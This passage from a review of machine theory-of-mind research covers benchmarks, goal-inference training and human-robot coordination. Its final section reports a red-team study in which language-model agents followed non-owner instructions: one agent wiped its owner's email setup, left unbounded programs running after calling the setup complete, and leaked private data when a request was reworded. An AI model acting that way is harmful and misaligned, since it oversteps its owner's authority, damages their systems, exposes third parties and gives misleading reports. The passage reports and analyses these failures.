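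The table shows accuracy on three of the five benchmarks they used, and the average over all five. AutoToM ran on GPT-4o.

| Method | MMToM-QA (searching a home) | MuMA-ToM (several agents) | Hi-ToM (beliefs about beliefs) | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 44.0% | 63.6% | 50.0% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro, asked directly | 50.8% | 62.2% | 57.5% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to take the person's perspective | 51.0% | 47.6% | 71.0% | 65.4% |
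| AutoToM | 75.5% | 81.4% | 72.5% | 80.9% |
| AutoToM, with the mental variables chosen by hand | 79.8% | 84.0% | 74.0% | 82.7% |

Every row except Gemini's used the same language model, so the improvement comes from the procedure. AutoToM did almost as well when it chose the mental variables itself as when the researchers chose them. But newer models have replaced both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, and the procedure may add less to a model that makes fewer mistakes without it.

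AutoToM also takes many calls to the language model for each answer. Looking back over the whole history took more computation and made the answers less accurate, because much of that history was irrelevant. Dropping unlikely possibilities early saves work. Without that step, the program used 53% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) for about the same accuracy. Even so, AutoToM may be too slow for a planner that has to update its guess every time Tom moves.

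### Helping and hindering in MuMA-ToM

MuMA-ToM is the benchmark in the table most relevant to frustrating others, because it includes questions about whether one agent is trying to help or hinder another. The perspective prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about beliefs about beliefs from 50% to 71%, but lowered its accuracy on MuMA-ToM from 63.6% to 47.6%. Taking one agent's perspective may not be enough to judge what that agent is trying to do to another.

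Hand-built methods also transferred badly. BIP-ALM, designed for questions about a single person searching a home, scored 76.7% on those questions but only 33.9% on MuMA-ToM. LIMP, designed for MuMA-ToM, scored 76.6% on it, and AutoToM scored higher without being tailored to the benchmark.

These scores cover the whole benchmark, which also includes questions about beliefs, so they don't show how well any of the methods recognises hindering. The comparison includes no human score. Where it used video, a separate step first converted the video to text, so the methods didn't have to detect the relevant movements themselves.

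### Training a model to give the probabilities

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, move the slow calculation into training. They start with a small language model and never tell it what anyone really wanted:

1. The model sees what a person has done so far and writes down several possible goals with a probability for each.
2. A planning program or a larger language model estimates how likely the person's actions would be under each goal.
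3. A second estimate covers how plausible each goal was to begin with. Putting an apple in the dishwasher, for instance, gets a very low value.
4. The model receives a reward based on these estimates, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely.

After training, the model gives its list of goals and probabilities in one pass, without the planner. If $q_i$ is the probability it gives to goal $m_i$, and $a$ stands for the actions so far, the reward is

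$$R=\sum_i q_i\log\big[P(a\mid m_i)\,P(m_i)\big]-\sum_i q_i\log q_i$$

The first sum is larger when the answer puts more probability on goals that explain the actions and were plausible beforehand. The second is the entropy of the answer, which is larger when the probability is more spread out.

For a given list of goals, the answer that Bayes' rule gives has the highest reward. For example, Tom's first step at the junction was to the right, which had a probability of 0.88 if he wanted A and 0.12 if he wanted B. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives A 88% and B 12%, and the reward for that answer is −0.69. The reward is −0.82 for giving A 100% and −1.12 for giving each 50%. Without the entropy term, giving A 100% would have the highest reward.

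This matters when the model has to help someone. In the household test described next, a helper using the trained model sped people up by 19.1%. The speedup fell to 5.2% when the researchers left the entropy term out of training, and to 10.3% when the model could give only one goal. Leaving out the plausibility estimate reduced it less, to 17.0%. Without that estimate, the model can do well by predicting that the person wants every object in the home, since almost any action fits that goal.

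The researchers tested helpers in a simulated grid, where a person wants to put two of eight coloured objects together, and in a simulated household, where a person does chores such as setting a table. Each helper acted on the goals that a language model inferred while the person worked. The speedup is the time the person takes alone divided by the time with help, minus 1, so a speedup of 19.1% means the task takes 16% less time.

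| What inferred the person's goal | Speedup in the grid | Speedup in the household |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.0% | −2.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, after MindZero training | 23.0% | 19.1% |

In the grid, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash changed their guesses so often that the helper kept changing direction and never picked up an object before the task ended. But the comparison favoured the trained model. The researchers gave the trained model the rule that the person always fetches the nearer object first, but left it out of the untrained models' prompts. They also ran the large models without extended reasoning, because the helper had to act in real time. This failure therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.2 can't infer these goals. In the household, the small trained model was only slightly ahead of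 Gemini 3 Flash.

Training didn't always work. Llama 3.2 3B improved only from 2.3% to 4.3%. It couldn't produce answers in the required format, so the researchers first trained it on sample answers from another model, and it seems to have copied the low quality of those answers as well.

Twelve people then did four of the household tasks alone and with each kind of help. The trained model sped them up by 19.7%, Gemini 3 Flash by 23.4% and the untrained small model by 2.6%. The difference between the trained model and Gemini wasn't statistically significant, though a study of this size could easily miss a real one.

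The model could propose goals that nobody had listed individually, but it had to build them from listed parts. The household prompt allowed five kinds of task, eleven kinds of object and five places to put things. The model could describe Tom's party only as "set up the table" with six wine glasses. That would be enough for a helper to fetch glasses, but Ruth wouldn't learn from it that the kitchen has to stay free until late.

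The tests also measured help to one person, with no bystander. In the grid, the helper avoided blocking that person because hand-written rules made it give way and keep out of their path, not because of the inferred goal.

### A robot that infers its partner's target

Someone who shares a task with a robot can also have a goal the robot can't see. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had people work with a robot arm to build a structure from nine coloured pieces. The person and the robot stood on opposite sides, and each knew only what the finished structure should look like from their own side. A piece placed to match the robot's view could therefore spoil the person's.

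The robot used the small model GPT-5.4 nano as follows:

1. It infers the person's target by inverse planning, using the model's predictions of what they would do for each possible target. It also takes account of what they say.
2. It chooses an intermediate aim, then a piece and a place to put it.
3. An ordinary program checks that the piece is available, fits, and has something under it. If not, the model tries again.

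Five participants each worked with this robot, with a version that skipped goal inference, and with a robot controlled by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. They finished every game with both language-model robots. Those games took an average of 5.2 steps with goal inference and 6.4 without, and participants' trust ratings averaged 84.9 and 81.1, respectively.

The totals are 26 and 32 steps, so one awkward game could explain much of the difference. Mangalindan and colleagues report no significance test. They also assigned the person's target at random for each game, and some targets may have been easier than others.

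The inference had little time to help because it ran only every second step. In a typical game it updated the probabilities twice, and the game was nearly over by the second update. The average probability of the true target started at 0.25 and rose with each update. The researchers also gave the robot a list of four targets that always included the true one, so the study doesn't show what it would do with a person whose target wasn't on the list. Both language-model robots could also talk with the person, who could tell them where to put a piece.

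The third robot failed in a different way. In simulation, two players using its policy always finished, in five steps on average. But four of the five people who played with it gave up because its behaviour frustrated them. It had learned to work with a partner that was also a trained policy, and people played differently. When the researchers paired it with a language-model planner in simulation, the pair failed all ten games. Two language-model planners together finished only six of ten games, so the people who finished every game with a language-model planner were probably doing much of the coordinating.

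### Knowing the answer and using it

If Ruth can say that Tom is expecting guests but still covers the table with papers, her inference hasn't helped him. A test made up only of questions wouldn't detect this failure. *MindZero* tested GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini 3 on both answering questions and guiding a helper. But the researchers let the models reason at length only when answering questions, so a difference between the two results could come from the shorter reasoning time when guiding the helper.

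A related test is whether a model's inferences about minds match its own predictions of behavior. Suppose Ruth infers from Tom's walk to the left cupboard that he wants salt. To be consistent, she should also predict that someone with Tom's beliefs who wants salt would walk to the left cupboard. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues tested GPT-4o for this consistency in a paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025).

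In their stories, a character stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is fifty steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers varied what the character liked, what the character believed was in each container and what was really there, which gave 243 combinations. For each one, the model predicted where the character would go. The researchers used Bayes' rule to infer from these predictions the mind of a character who had gone to the box or the basket. They then compared the result with the model's answers when asked about the character's mind directly.

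The two didn't correlate positively. In a second set of stories with the same logical structure, the correlation was 0.03 for beliefs and 0.57 for desires. Muchovej and colleagues describe these correlations as similarly low, but 0.57 is substantial, so their evidence is much stronger for beliefs than for desires.

The model did better on an easier test. The researchers took the mental state it had inferred from an action and asked it what someone in that state would do. In the second set of stories, its answer matched the original action more than 80% of the time. A high score was easier to get because there were only two possible actions and many mental states lead to each.

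The model dates from May 2024, so its results are out of date, but the test would be useful for any model that plans around other people. If Ruth's predictions of what Tom will do don't follow from what she thinks he wants, correctly inferring what he wants may not help her choose a plan.

### Could success come from patterns in the stories?

Many tests of theory of mind use stories that a program generates from a template. In a typical story, a character puts something away, leaves, and comes back after someone has moved it. A model that has read thousands of such stories might pick the right answer by recognising the plot.

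Nguyen's survey in *ToM4AI 2025* reports that models such as GPT-4 matched children aged seven to ten on some theory-of-mind tests and adults on others. It also reports that models failed when the test stories were changed slightly, and that most failed harder benchmarks. Some benchmark questions may also have been in the models' training data.

The main reply is that a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal activity can identify what a character in a story believes. When researchers alter that activity, the model's answers about beliefs change too. This suggests that the model uses some representation of the belief, although it might still form that representation from familiar wording and fail on an unfamiliar story.

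Another reply, from Muchovej and colleagues, is that a model might have a theory of mind unlike a human one, so a wrong answer by human standards doesn't prove that it has none. They therefore tested GPT-4o for consistency. But, as the objection would predict, its answers were also inconsistent between the two sets of stories, even though both had the same logic.

A model's success at helping a moving person is harder to explain as recognising a plot. MindZero's helper worked in apartments it hadn't seen in training, and it helped real people finish tasks faster. But the tasks were still the same few kinds of chore, so familiar patterns may have been enough, just as the rule about shutting the fridge is usually enough.

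### Agents that work for one person among many

Language-model agents now manage people's email and files, where an instruction from one person can affect another. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six such agents for two weeks, using the language models Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts and chat channels, and could run programs on their own virtual machines. Each had an owner, but other people could also write to it, and twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail.

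In several cases, an agent left its owner worse off by following an instruction that the owner hadn't given and didn't know about. One researcher, Natalie, told an agent called Ash a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, but it found that it could reset its whole email setup, which it called a "nuclear" option. It checked with Natalie first, and she approved. After the reset, Ash lost access to its email, and its owner, Chris, had to reinstall the setup by hand. The secret was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

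Ash's warning suggests that it recognised the reset as drastic. But it asked for confirmation from Natalie, who wanted the message gone, and not from Chris, who would lose the email setup. The reset blocked Chris's goal of having an agent that could handle email, at least until he repaired it, and didn't even achieve Natalie's goal.

In another case, someone other than the owner asked Ash to keep monitoring a file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the person asked what would happen with ten files, Ash listed problems including "Resource waste". It then left both programs running and offered to build a larger version. This is a small example of an agent describing a problem but not acting on it to spare its owner.

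Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, Doug and Mira, agreed to keep a record of all their conversations with Natalie. She then sent about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 megabytes each, until the email server stopped working. Neither agent told the owner, Andy, that his storage was filling up.

The wording of a request could also determine whether an agent protected someone. An agent called Jarvis refused to give a stranger the social security number in its fictional owner's email. When the stranger asked for the full email instead, Jarvis sent it, including the number, bank details and medical information. One would expect this failure from an agent that reacts to sensitive-sounding words without working out how its reply would affect the owner.

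Giving in to one person's complaint can take something away from others. Ash published the names of six researchers without asking them. One of them, Alex, objected and kept demanding more, until Ash agreed to leave the shared chat server and told people outside the dispute that it would no longer respond to them. Ash stayed only because Chris told it to.

The agents did sometimes protect a third party. When a researcher asked Doug to arrange a meeting with Andy, Doug grew suspicious and refused, but gave away Andy's private email address in the process.

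These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate failure rates. They selected which cases to describe, their participants were looking for weaknesses, and the software was at an early stage. None of the studies of language models described here measures how often an agent frustrates people who didn't instruct it. To find out, researchers would have to give agents ordinary tasks and record what everyone affected could have done if the agent had never acted.
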